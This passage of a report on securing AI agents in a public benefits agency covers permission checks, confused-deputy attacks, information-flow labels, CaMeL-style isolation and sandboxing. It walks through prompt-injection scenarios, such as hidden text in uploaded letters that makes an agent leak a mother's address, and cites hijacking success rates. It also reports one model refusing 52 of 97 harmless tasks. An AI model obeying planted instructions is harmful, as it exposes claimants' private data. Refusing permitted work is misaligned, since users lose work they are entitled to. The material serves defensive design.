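| Read the claimant's wage data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Correct the claimant's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Open a neighbour's claim | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Close the claim | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Open the fraud team's note on the claim | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Reduce the payment | Yes | With approval | Yes | Waits for an official |

The three refusals have different causes. The neighbour's claim is irrelevant to the task. Closing the claim could be relevant, since the new wages may end the claimant's entitlement, but the agency has reserved closures for its staff. The agent is allowed to open fraud notes because it also works for the fraud team, but this caseworker isn't allowed to see them. If the agency ignored the caseworker's access rights, she could learn about a secret inquiry by asking the agent for a summary.

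The intersection is usually much smaller than any of the three sets. Suppose the caseworker can open all 40,000 claims in her region, the agent can open the 1,000 in the day's queue, and the task covers one claim. If an attacker uses a planted instruction to take over the agent during this case, the attacker can reach only one household's records.

The agency should fix the task's rights before the agent opens the file, for example from the type of form that the claimant submitted. If the model instead works out what the task requires from the claimant's documents, anyone who can upload a document can expand the task. The rights for a form reporting a new job and address would cover wages, the household, the address and the payment, but not the bank account. If the agent then followed the instructions in white type in the doctor's letter, the policy decision point would refuse the change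 of account. A fraudster could still submit the form for new bank details in the claimant's name, and that request would pass all three tests, so changes to bank details also need an approval gate.

The user's rights are also harder to define when no caseworker starts the task. If a systems administrator schedules the agent to work through the queue, the administrator's rights may cover almost everything and so place almost no limit on the agent. The agency should instead create a role for the queue, with only the rights a caseworker would need to process it.

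### Why the agent should not inherit its user's rights

The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it log in as the person it helps. NIST says people commonly give agents their personal and workplace credentials. It also describes agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account and can do anything the employee can.

When an agent acts through an employee's account, it is difficult to hold anyone responsible. FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log might show that the account opened a record without showing whether the employee or the agent did it. The article mentions that the US Social Security Administration recently asked industry for advice on a strategy that includes agents. Such an agency would need to know which of them had acted whenever a claimant disputed a decision.

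People also tend to have more access than they use, and agencies tolerate this partly because people are slow. A caseworker with access to 40,000 claims has no time to read them all and could lose her job for browsing. Neither limit applies to an agent. NIST notes that agents may try many routes to a goal, and with broad access they may delete whole datasets in the process. The Government of Canada recommends limits on data and on the rate of calls. At the benefits agency, a normal case takes ten or eleven calls, so a cap of 15 per case would allow a few retries and stop an agent that had started searching through the records at large.

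FedScoop gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can open several document stores. An agent that summarises documents in one of them may need to read a single dataset, but it does not need to change records or query the other stores. Giving the agent a separate identity lets administrators grant it only the rights it needs.

The main argument for inheritance is convenience, and it has some merit. Without it, each of the Pentagon's 100,000 or more custom agents would need its own identity, rights and owner, which is too many to manage by hand. NIST expects agents on employees' own computers to persist, and suggests confining them within tightly controlled software or a sandbox. That compromise is reasonable for an agent that formats slides but poor for one that opens case files.

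### Checking at every call

If the agency checks the agent's permissions at every tool call, a new restriction applies to the agent's next request. Suppose a claimant tells the agency at noon that her violent former partner is looking for her, and staff restrict access to her address. An agent whose permissions were checked only when it started work that morning could still read the address and put it in a letter.

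The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same weakness in a hypothetical customer support scenario. An organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its agent without properly reviewing the component's permissions. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on approvals stored at start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle bills and refunds.

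Kovalsky adds that existing security systems are poorly suited to catching this. Systems that repeatedly recheck whether a user can be trusted rely mostly on human signals, such as location and behaviour. An agent may log in once and then work for the rest of the session without triggering another check.

Checking every call adds little time. If each check takes a tenth of a second, a normal case with ten calls takes one second longer. But the check can only apply the rules the agency has written.

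### Sub-agents and expiry

Some agents create other agents to do part of their work. For example, the main agent processing claim 4417 might ask a sub-agent to find the employer's name on a payslip. The sub-agent should receive only those of the main agent's rights that it needs for this job. It may read one document for one minute, and it may not write anything or create another agent. If the payslip contains a planted instruction to change the address, the sub-agent cannot obey it, although it could still pass a false answer back to the main agent.

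An agent should give each sub-agent it creates fewer rights than it has itself, and the sub-agent's token should expire no later than the agent's own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first. The token should also identify the whole chain, from the caseworker through the main agent to the sub-agent, so that investigators can trace an action back to a person. The Government of Canada wants departments to designate who is accountable for any sub-agents that an agent uses.

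An agent's identity also needs an end date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a risk review by the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation. The risks include identities that still exist after an organisation has retired the agent, and unused credentials that an attacker could exploit. The Government of Canada would have departments pause, reassign or deactivate an official's agents when the official leaves, unless someone else explicitly takes responsibility for them.

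Rights can also grow without anyone deciding to expand them, which Kovalsky calls "authority drift". An agent may gain the access of a system it connects to, or a developer may add a tool to solve an urgent problem. Broad access is also quicker to set up, and few people go back to narrow it once the agent works. Kantara describes a related problem, in which an agent's abilities change while its authorisation stays the same. Routine expiry helps with both problems because someone has to justify each right again to renew it. Revoking rights in an emergency requires a faster mechanism.

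### The confused deputy

People who have no identity or rights in a system may be able to exploit those of an agent. In the hypothetical procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the attacker controls only a minor tool in the agent's workflow, but the agent has broad rights over finance and contracts.

The tool has no right to approve payments, so the attacker cannot use it to pay anyone directly. But the agent does have that right, and the attacker can use the tool to send the agent carefully worded requests. The finance system then receives a payment request from a trusted agent with the correct credentials, and pays. The agent is the confused deputy because it has used its own authority for someone who had none.

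The remedy is to send the original requester's authority along with the request. Under the intersection rule, a payment request must identify a person with the right to approve that payment, and no such person made the compromised tool's request. The same rule would stop the invented insider who asks a patching agent to "clean up the firewall logs", since the insider has no right to alter them.

The rule is weaker if the attack comes while the agent is working for a genuine approver on a genuine payment. The user and the agent then both have the necessary rights, so only the task definition can block the request. A task defined as "pay suppliers" would let the fraud through. Specifying the contract, the supplier's account and the maximum amount would stop it, unless the attacker had already altered those details in the system that defines the task.

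According to Biometric Update, NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of delegation, least privilege, policy kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. Delegation identifies the person behind the request, and least privilege limits what the agent can do for anyone. Because the policy is separate, an attacker cannot change the rules by persuading the model. A deterministic decision stays the same however the attacker words the request.

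### Permitted tools with unpermitted effects

A rule that allows or refuses a tool by name may not account for what the tool does. In the Government of Canada's ticket-closing case, also an invented scenario, the agent has no permission to close tickets, but the ticketing software automatically closes some after the agent's permitted actions.

In the version of the story meant to show good practice, the department has prepared well and runs the agent in "draft only" mode, but the agent's drafts still trigger ticket closures when demand surges. The limit on permissions does not prevent this because the ticketing software closes the tickets itself. The department avoids lasting harm because an alert goes off and staff reopen the tickets.

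The benefits agency could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose it lets the agent update records without approval, and 60 of the 1,000 daily updates change a claimant's employment status. If the payment system recalculates benefits overnight whenever that field changes, the agent causes 60 payment changes a day that no official has approved, more than the 50 that go through the approval gate. Before letting the agent change a field, the agency should find out what other software does when that field changes. It should also copy those automatic processes into its test environment, since a sandbox that imitates only the database would not reveal the problem.

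The Government of Canada calls its general approach "bounded autonomy". Each agent has tight, explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope, and a trained owner who is recorded as responsible for it. Users see a label, such as "read only", and a short list in plain language of what the agent can and cannot do. For claim 4417, the caseworker's screen might show that the agent can read the claim and correct the address, but cannot change bank details or close the claim. The label is useful only if someone has checked it against the agent's actual effects, because it can be wrong, as "draft only" was in the ticket-closing case.

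### NIST's design tenets

Booth and colleagues published their ten tenets on 27 October 2026. The tenets grew out of *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) that drew more than 600 responses.

As Biometric Update summarises the tenets, each agent has its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it serves, and investigators can trace it to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. People become involved as the stakes rise. The organisation separates what the agent is permitted to do from what it chooses to attempt, and keeps tamper-evident records of its actions. Organisations should apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its operating environment, and the data and tools it can use.

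NIST's August post predates the tenets but gives a fair idea of where current standards fall short of them. The table compares the main requirements with the state of the standards as NIST described it in August.

| Requirement | Available | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity | SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software; OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting access | Agent credentials tied to a member of the public |
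| Minimal, temporary access | Short-lived tokens that work for one service | Routine use of access granted only when needed |
| Delegation that narrows | OAuth 2.0 for simple delegation | Transaction Tokens, which would carry limits along a chain of agents |
| Decisions outside the model | AuthZen, a common format for questions to a policy decision point | Replacement of broad, role-based rights |
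| Human involvement | Early practices, such as approving a plan in advance | A standard |

An agency can therefore do most of what the wage-data example requires with existing standards. Long chains of agents are harder to handle, as are agents used by members of the public. If a claimant gives her password to an AI assistant and it logs in to the benefits website, the agency may be unable to tell the assistant from the claimant.

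The standards may also change considerably. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, one of the NIST officials behind the tenets, said standards are normally much more mature when his centre begins this kind of project. He said experts disagree about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, although more favour adapting them. An agency that buys a permission system now should make sure it can replace individual parts later.

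### Programmable permissions

A fixed list of permissions for each agent is too coarse for the intersection rule, because the task changes with every case. Researchers have therefore built systems that let developers write permissions as short programs. *Progent* (2025) describes one such system. The developer wraps each of the agent's tools in software and writes rules that always apply, and the system adds further rules for each user request. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions, and the developer can specify what happens after a refusal.

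When the agent is working on claim 4417, one rule might allow it to call the wage tool only for that claim. Another might forbid all calls to the bank-details tool and send any attempt to a caseworker. The wrapper checks every call against these rules before the tool runs, so whether a call is allowed does not depend on the model noticing an attack.

Writing separate rules by hand for 1,000 cases a day would be impractical, so *Progent* also uses a language model to write them. The model reads the user's request and proposes the permissions needed to carry it out. After a tool returns a result, a model can check whether the permissions need to change and write any update.

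*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that if a tool result contains an attacker's instructions, the update may accidentally loosen the rules meant to contain the attack. For example, text planted in the doctor's letter might state that the claimant has asked for a new bank account, and the model might add the permission to change it. A safer design would let the model narrow permissions by itself but require a person, or a trusted record such as the original form, to widen them.

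The paper also notes that *Progent* controls only tool calls. False or harmful text in the agent's answers could still mislead a caseworker. Hand-written rules are also prone to mistakes. *Progent* includes tools that check whether rules are well formed and whether their conditions overlap, but these cannot detect a missing rule.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, keep language models out of the final decision altogether. Their system examines the agent's identity, the action, the record involved, the purpose, the circumstances, the supporting evidence and the time. Its decision follows a fixed order:

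- Deny, if any matching rule forbids the action.
- Otherwise send it for human review, if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
- Otherwise allow it.

A prohibition always overrides a permission, so nobody can cancel it by adding a more permissive rule. Evidence must also be of the right type. If a payment reduction requires a wage record from the employer, ten emails from the claimant will not substitute for it. The system uses a learned statistical score to help decide whether a piece of evidence is trustworthy enough to count, but a high score cannot authorise an action by itself.

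The researchers tested the system on 60,000 invented cases from five sectors, including public administration. It decided 98.88% of them correctly. It never allowed an action that it should have stopped, and none of the simulated attacks succeeded. In a separate test, the live service handled 40,040 requests, about four days' work at the benefits agency, without a failure.

These are good results, but the same team built the system and wrote the test cases. The team also assumes that attackers cannot reach the rules, the keys or the official sources of evidence, but a real attacker might well try those first. The accuracy figure measures decisions about proposed actions, not how often an agent finishes its work.

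### The cost of strict rules

An accuracy of 98.88% leaves about 670 wrong decisions among the 60,000 cases. None of them let through an action that the system should have stopped, so they must have held or refused legitimate actions, or confused refusal with review. Such mistakes are safer than letting through a forbidden action, but they still interrupt work. If the same error rate applied independently to each of the ten calls in a normal case, about 11% of cases (1 − 0.9888¹⁰) would have at least one wrong decision, or around 107 cases a day at the benefits agency. The true number might be much lower, because most of the agency's calls are routine reads that are easy to write rules for.

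Mohsenzadegan and colleagues found further signs of excessive caution when they tested 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules. Two people judged the cases independently and agreed on every one. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to their judgments than the rule-based systems did. This is evidence against using fixed rules for every decision, but it does not show that the agency should let a model decide, because a model that judges ordinary cases better may still follow a planted instruction. The agency could let a model explain held cases to the reviewer while fixed rules continue to control what happens.

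Rules are hardest to write for open-ended work. The agency can list in advance what an agent needs to change an address, but not what it needs to investigate why payments in one region have risen, because each finding determines which records matter next. Narrow rules would stop the agent from following unexpected clues, but rules broad enough to allow this would give it access to every claim in the region.

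Asking a person to approve each new source could lead to what NIST calls "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them by reflex. NIST mentions plans that users approve in advance as one possible remedy. For the regional investigation, the agency could approve a plan that starts with totals and records without names, and require the agent to get further approval before it opens individual claims. If staff cannot even outline the work, the agency should probably keep the task with human analysts for now.

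### Introducing rules gradually

An agency can phase in the agent's rules as well as the agent itself. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose running a new rule in shadow mode, where the system records the decisions the rule would have produced but continues to apply the old rules. Staff then check which actions the new rule would newly allow, send for review or deny, and activate it if they are satisfied. The system keeps every version of the rules, so an auditor can later reconstruct a decision under the version that applied at the time.

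Suppose the benefits agency has reached the wider-authority stage, in which its agent sends 900 routine letters a day without approval. To protect claimants from someone who changes their address to intercept the next letter, the agency wants a person to approve any letter sent within 14 days of an address change. It runs the rule in shadow mode for 20 working days, during which the agent sends 18,000 routine letters.

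In the comparison, the rule would have held 1,100 of the letters, or 55 a day, raising daily approvals from 150 to 205. Staff find from a sample that most are bare acknowledgements with no private information. They limit the rule to letters that mention income or a claim number, which reduces the total to 300, or 15 a day. Daily approvals would then rise only to 165, and staff would still see the letters that a thief would want.

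A trial of this kind leaves the old risk in place while it runs, because the letters still go out. If the agency knows that someone is exploiting the gap, it should activate the stricter rule immediately and accept the extra work. A rule that loosens restrictions can safely stay in shadow mode for longer, because the stricter rule remains in force. Staff should look most closely at the actions the looser rule would newly allow.

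Shadow mode also cannot show how the agent will react to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. The agent might stop and report the problem, or look for another way to send the letter. The agency can test this by refusing the same requests in a sandbox. It can then activate the rule for perhaps 50 of the 1,000 live cases a day and watch what the agent does after each refusal.

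## Keeping sensitive data from leaking through the agent

A policy decision point can check every tool call correctly and still let private information out, because it controls which tools an agent uses and on which records, but not what the agent writes in a letter.

Suppose a father tells the benefits agency that his daughter has moved in with her mother, and he uploads a letter from her school as evidence. The agent has reached the wider-authority stage, so it can send routine letters without approval. To work out who should receive the child payment, it opens the household record, which contains the mother's new address. It then opens the school letter. The father has added a passage to it asking automated readers to include the household's current details in the reply. The agent sends him a confirmation that includes the mother's address, though she may have moved to get away from him.

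The intersection rule does not prevent this, because the caseworker and the agent are both allowed to read the household record, and the task requires them to. The letter goes to the right person about the right claim. The agent might include the address even without a planted passage, because doing so seemed helpful.

An agent can also leak information through tools that don't look like communication tools. *Parallax* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords, writes them into a web address and requests that address. Network limits can block many of these routes, but the agency can't block the channel it uses to write to claimants.

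### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for this danger. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only with supervision, either human approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on the "lethal trifecta", a similar warning from the software developer Simon Willison. The benefits agent has all three in every case, so the agency would have to remove one.

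| What the agency removes | How | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Staff read claimants' uploads themselves | Staff must handle documents in up to 1,000 cases a day |
| Private data | The agent sees only invented claims | The agent stays in the sandbox |
| Changes and outside communication | Staff approve every letter, update and payment | 2,050 approvals a day |

On a strict reading, then, the agency can never go beyond drafting with approval while its agent reads what claimants upload. But Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another if the switch breaks the path an attack would take. For example, one session could read the school letter and return only the child's date of birth and the date of the move, which leave little room for an attacker's instruction. A new session that never sees the letter could then update the claim.

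Removing untrusted inputs is also hard because caseworkers paste claimants' emails into case notes, so a document written by a trusted official may contain an outsider's words. Meta suggests filtering data by author, but the agency would need to know who wrote each passage, not just who saved the file. The rule also doesn't address honest errors or excessive privileges, and Meta acknowledges that it can fail if people approve warnings blindly.

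One of the Government of Canada's fictional case studies applies much the same idea. A monitoring agent scans documents, follows instructions embedded in one of them and exposes sensitive information. In the version meant to show good practice, staff test the agent beforehand with misleading text and tell it to ignore instructions in documents. They also give it read-only access, permit only a few actions, such as adding a tag or routing a document for review, and block external sharing by default. The software strips links and scripts from each document, leaving plain text.

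The restrictions on actions and sharing provide most of the protection, because they still apply if the model follows a planted instruction. Converting documents to plain text is only a partial defence, since words in white type survive the conversion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking inputs and filtering out planted instructions, but say input controls only partially mitigate many common risks.

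### How often attacks succeed

Recent models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more resistant models of its time. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments where an agent works on an ordinary task and encounters text that tries to divert it. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

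The model is now obsolete, but the jump from 11% to 81% is still a good reason to distrust tests that use only known attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a public competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply.

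Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always safer. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

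*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models from 2026, each tested on 949 attack cases. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks designed around its weaknesses. Even for the attacks tested, zero successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

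A fraudster can also upload more than one document. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The real figure could be lower, because some attacks never work, even when repeated. But a single success could disclose a woman's address, so the agency needs a defence that doesn't depend on the model resisting every attack.

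### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, and software outside the model carries the label over to anything the agent produces from it. An output takes the highest label among its inputs, and the agent may not write it to a place with a lower label. For an output *y* made from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and sent to destination *d*:

label(*y*) = max(label(*x*₁), …, label(*x*ₙ))

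The write may go ahead only if label(*y*) ≤ label(*d*).

The limit on writing comes from the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in 1973 for military computers that held documents at several levels of classification. Like the existing rules for paper documents, the model barred a user with secret clearance from reading top-secret files. It also stopped a program working at the secret level from writing to an unclassified file. Without that rule, a faulty or malicious program run by a cleared user could copy secrets to where anyone could read them. Dorothy Denning extended the approach in 1976 to labels that can't all be placed in a single ranking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) draws on both works for its labelling scheme for agents.

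The benefits agency needs labels of Denning's more general kind. The father's wages and the mother's address are both personal data, but he may see only his wages. Each label can therefore list the people who may read the data, and an output keeps only the readers that all its inputs have in common:

{father, caseworkers} ∩ {mother, caseworkers} = {caseworkers}

The father is not permitted to read a letter that draws on both records, so the software holds it, whether the address got in through an attack or a mistake by the model.

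Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a scheme that labels data as trusted or untrusted. Anything the agent derives from the school letter would be untrusted, and the agency could forbid untrusted data from determining a bank account or the recipient of a letter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends using labels alongside least-privilege controls, not in place of them.

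A language model mixes everything it reads, so software usually can't trace a sentence to the record it came from. A cautious system therefore gives each output the labels of everything the model has read. Once the agent has read the household record, the system would hold even a letter that says only "we have received your form".

### Separating planning from reading

A partial solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the task. The quarantined model reads untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the results where the planning model can't see them. The software also records where each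 value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL.

In the father's case, the program might open the household record, get the date of the move from the school letter, update the claim and send a standard confirmation. The planted passage reaches only the quarantined model. It might make that model return the wrong date, but it cannot add a step to the program.

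The mother's address could still get out if the program asked the quarantined model to write the confirmation using the household record and the school letter. The planted passage would then change the text of the confirmation without changing the program's steps. To stop this, the agency would need reader labels or a fixed template with no space for an address. CaMeL can enforce the labels only if the agency writes the policies.

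The protection also weakens when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the agent that sent notifications. That agent treated the whole request as an instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' multi-CaMeL design sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

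They tested both designs on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in tests without attacks, the share of 97 tasks that the agents completed.

| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: CaMeL | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: CaMeL | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
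| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because it associated the test environment with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks with no defence and 84.4% with either design.

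The defence is clearly valuable for older models, although it leaves them of little use. Its value is less clear for GPT-5.5, whose task completion rate fell by about 21 percentage points with the defence, although all the attacks had failed without it. An agency that adopts multi-CaMeL with such a model would gain protection only against attacks that the benchmark does not contain. Given what happened when CAISI wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accepting fewer completed tasks in exchange for that protection seems reasonable where a leak could endanger someone.

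The loss in performance also depends on the type of work. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 79.5% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. That constraint should matter less for changes of address than for open-ended investigations.

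### What labels cost in blocked work

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any data-flow policies, so the table doesn't show how much enforcing labels reduces task completion. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives a rough indication by comparing CaMeL with its own system, ELBA, which lets a model that has read untrusted text keep using tools as long as the labels allow each call. ELBA completed about 15% more tasks than CaMeL without label policies, but roughly twice as many as CaMeL when both had them. If ELBA did no better with policies than without, enforcement must have prevented CaMeL from completing around 40% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

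Labels are so restrictive because they accumulate. At the benefits agency, the household record is the third of the agent's eight reads. If it carries a restrictive label, that label applies to the third call and every call after it, which is eight of the ten calls in a normal case. If the agent reads the household record last, only three calls carry the label, but one of them is the letter, the most important call.

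Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this effect, known as label creep, in systems of several agents. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. In a 20-call task with five working agents and four sensitive calls, passing everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout, because the coordinator picked up every label it relayed. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread of labels. So did using more agents, but in a fully connected system, going from five agents to twenty raises the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190.

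No layout eliminated label creep. The simulation used no language model and measured how far labels spread, not how much work they blocked, so its percentages don't directly show how many letters would be delayed. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that many existing methods of tracking information also slow agents down considerably.

Suppose 180 of the benefits agency's 900 routine daily letters come from cases where the household record covers an adult who lives elsewhere. A cautious system would hold all of them for approval, on top of the 150 approvals staff already handle each day at the wider-authority stage. If only three contained something they shouldn't, staff would check 177 harmless letters to find them.

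The agency can reduce the number of extra letters staff must approve by declassifying some information, which means relaxing its label under a fixed rule. For example, a separate agent could read the household record and report only whether the child now lives with another parent. If the agency has decided that the father may know the answer, the main agent can use it in his letter without seeing the mother's address. If this works in 160 of the 180 cases, staff have only 20 extra letters to approve.

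Each such rule is also a deliberate gap in the defence. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so an agent that chose its own questions could work out the mother's address one answer at a time. The agency should therefore write the question itself and let the agent ask it only once per case.

### Harmless records that become sensitive together

When unclassified facts become secret in combination, US officials call it classification by compilation. Civilian agencies have the same problem with personal data.

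Suppose twelve women with children report a move to the same address over a year. Each report is an ordinary personal record, but together they probably reveal the location of a women's refuge. If an agent preparing a regional housing report lists the addresses with the most new claims, the refuge could be near the top. The list takes the highest label among its inputs, which is still "personal", so the agent is allowed to write it to any folder approved for personal data.

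The agency also needs rules for combinations of data. For example, it could give a higher label to any output that groups more than five claims by address, or limit how many households' records the agent may draw on in one task. But officials can write rules only for the combinations they think of, and an agent that handles 1,000 cases a day will come across many more than a caseworker who handles 30. Requiring approval for every output that draws on several households would cover the unforeseen combinations too, but it would also give staff more work.

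### What the agent remembers between cases

An agent that keeps nothing from a case after finishing it can't build up combinations of data over time. The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI distinguishes between state, which lasts for one task, short-term memory, which lasts for one session, and long-term memory, which lasts across sessions. It says agencies should define what memory may store and for how long, be able to audit and purge it, and protect it from leakage and poisoning.

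Long-term memory can undo the limits on an agent's permissions. Suppose the agent handles the mother's change of address on Monday and saves a summary. On Tuesday it works on the father's claim, and the policy decision point correctly refuses to let it open the mother's. But the agent can still read the summary it saved about her.

Poisoning occurs when false information or a planted instruction gets into memory and influences later work. A passage in one claimant's upload might affect one case if the agent doesn't save it, but up to 1,000 cases a day if the agent saves it as general advice. Staff may not notice until long after the original case has closed.

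*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes labelling everything an agent writes to memory or retrieves from it. This would keep the mother's summary out of the father's case, but it could make label creep permanent. In the simulation by Gregory and colleagues, agents have persistent memory and their labels never come down. If a benefits agent worked this way, reading one restricted file on Monday morning could leave it unable to send an ordinary letter for the rest of the week.

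The benefits agency should probably clear the agent's memory after every case and keep general lessons in a separate handbook that staff approve. "Ask for a tenancy agreement when a couple separates" could go in the handbook, but not the couple's names and address. The agency still has to keep official records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, but it can store them where the agent can't retrieve them.

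### What the model's supplier can see

If a company hosts the model on its own servers, everything the model reads goes to that company. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the server ordinarily has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The server therefore counts as a destination under the rule for labels, and the agency should not send it data with a higher label than the agency has approved for that server. At the benefits agency, the supplier would receive all 7,000 pieces of personal information that the agent opens each day.

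It would receive many of them repeatedly. Most models keep nothing between requests by default, as the Australian Government's addendum notes, so the surrounding software typically resends the accumulated text at each step. A case with ten tool calls takes eleven requests to the model, one to choose each call and one to finish. The household record arrives with the third call's result, so the last eight requests include it.

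The contract and settings determine what the supplier may keep. The agency should find out whether the supplier stores requests to detect misuse, which of its employees and subcontractors can read them, whether it trains later models on them, and which country's courts could order their disclosure. Even if the contract requires deletion, the agency can't easily verify from outside that the supplier has complied. The agency can avoid much of this exposure by hosting a model on its own computers, but it then has to secure those computers and may have to use a less capable model.

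The two-model design allows a compromise in which a supplier hosts the planning model, which needs only the request and a description of the tools, and the agency hosts the quarantined model, which reads the case files. The request would have to leave out private details. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model for both roles and accessed it through an outside service, so their results don't show how well this arrangement would work.

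The agency can also replace details with placeholders before any text reaches the model. To decide who should receive the child payment, the model needs input showing that the daughter lives with her mother, but it doesn't need their address. The surrounding software can send "address 2" instead, and fill in the real address when it prints a letter. It must also check who will read the letter, so that it doesn't print the mother's address on the father's copy.

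## Running the agent in a sandbox

Permission checks and data labels protect claimants only if every action passes through the software that applies them. An agent that can run commands on a computer might reach a database or a website without going through that software. A sandbox should prevent this.

The benefits agency needs sandboxes for two purposes. Before deployment, staff use one to test the agent on invented claims and imitations of the agency's systems. In live service, a sandbox confines the commands the agent runs while it works on real claims. Suppose 60 of the day's 1,000 cases come from self-employed claimants who upload spreadsheets of their earnings. For each case, the agent writes and runs a short program to add up the earnings, which adds 60 tool calls to the usual 10,050. A spreadsheet may contain a planted instruction, so the agency can't assume the program will only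 do sums.

Testing and live use carry different risks. In a test sandbox, staff deliberately provoke the agent and may run it without the supplier's usual safety filters, but the sandbox holds nothing worth stealing and the agency can seal it off from real systems and data. A live sandbox holds a real household's income data, and the agency must leave a narrow opening so that results can reach the rest of the system.

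### Six layers of isolation

The innermost layer is the process, which is a single running program. The operating system can run the earnings program under an account with almost no rights and cap the memory and time it uses. This stops the program from opening other users' private files or tying up the machine with an endless loop. The program can still see much of the machine, including any file that someone has left open to every account.

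A container gives a program its own files and hides the machine's other programs from it. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Podala Narasimha points out that a single kernel flaw can let a program escape, so he wants stronger isolation for programs written by an agent. One option, gVisor, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one, but it slows programs that make many requests to the operating system.

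A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the kernel. A program that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and can reach the real computer only by exploiting another flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. But a virtual machine with an open internet connection doesn't stop the program from posting a claimant's earnings on a public website.

The network layer controls which other machines a program can contact. The earnings program needs none, so the agency can block them all. The software that runs the agent needs at least two connections, to the model and to the gateway in front of the agency's tools. Data can still leave through any connection that remains open.

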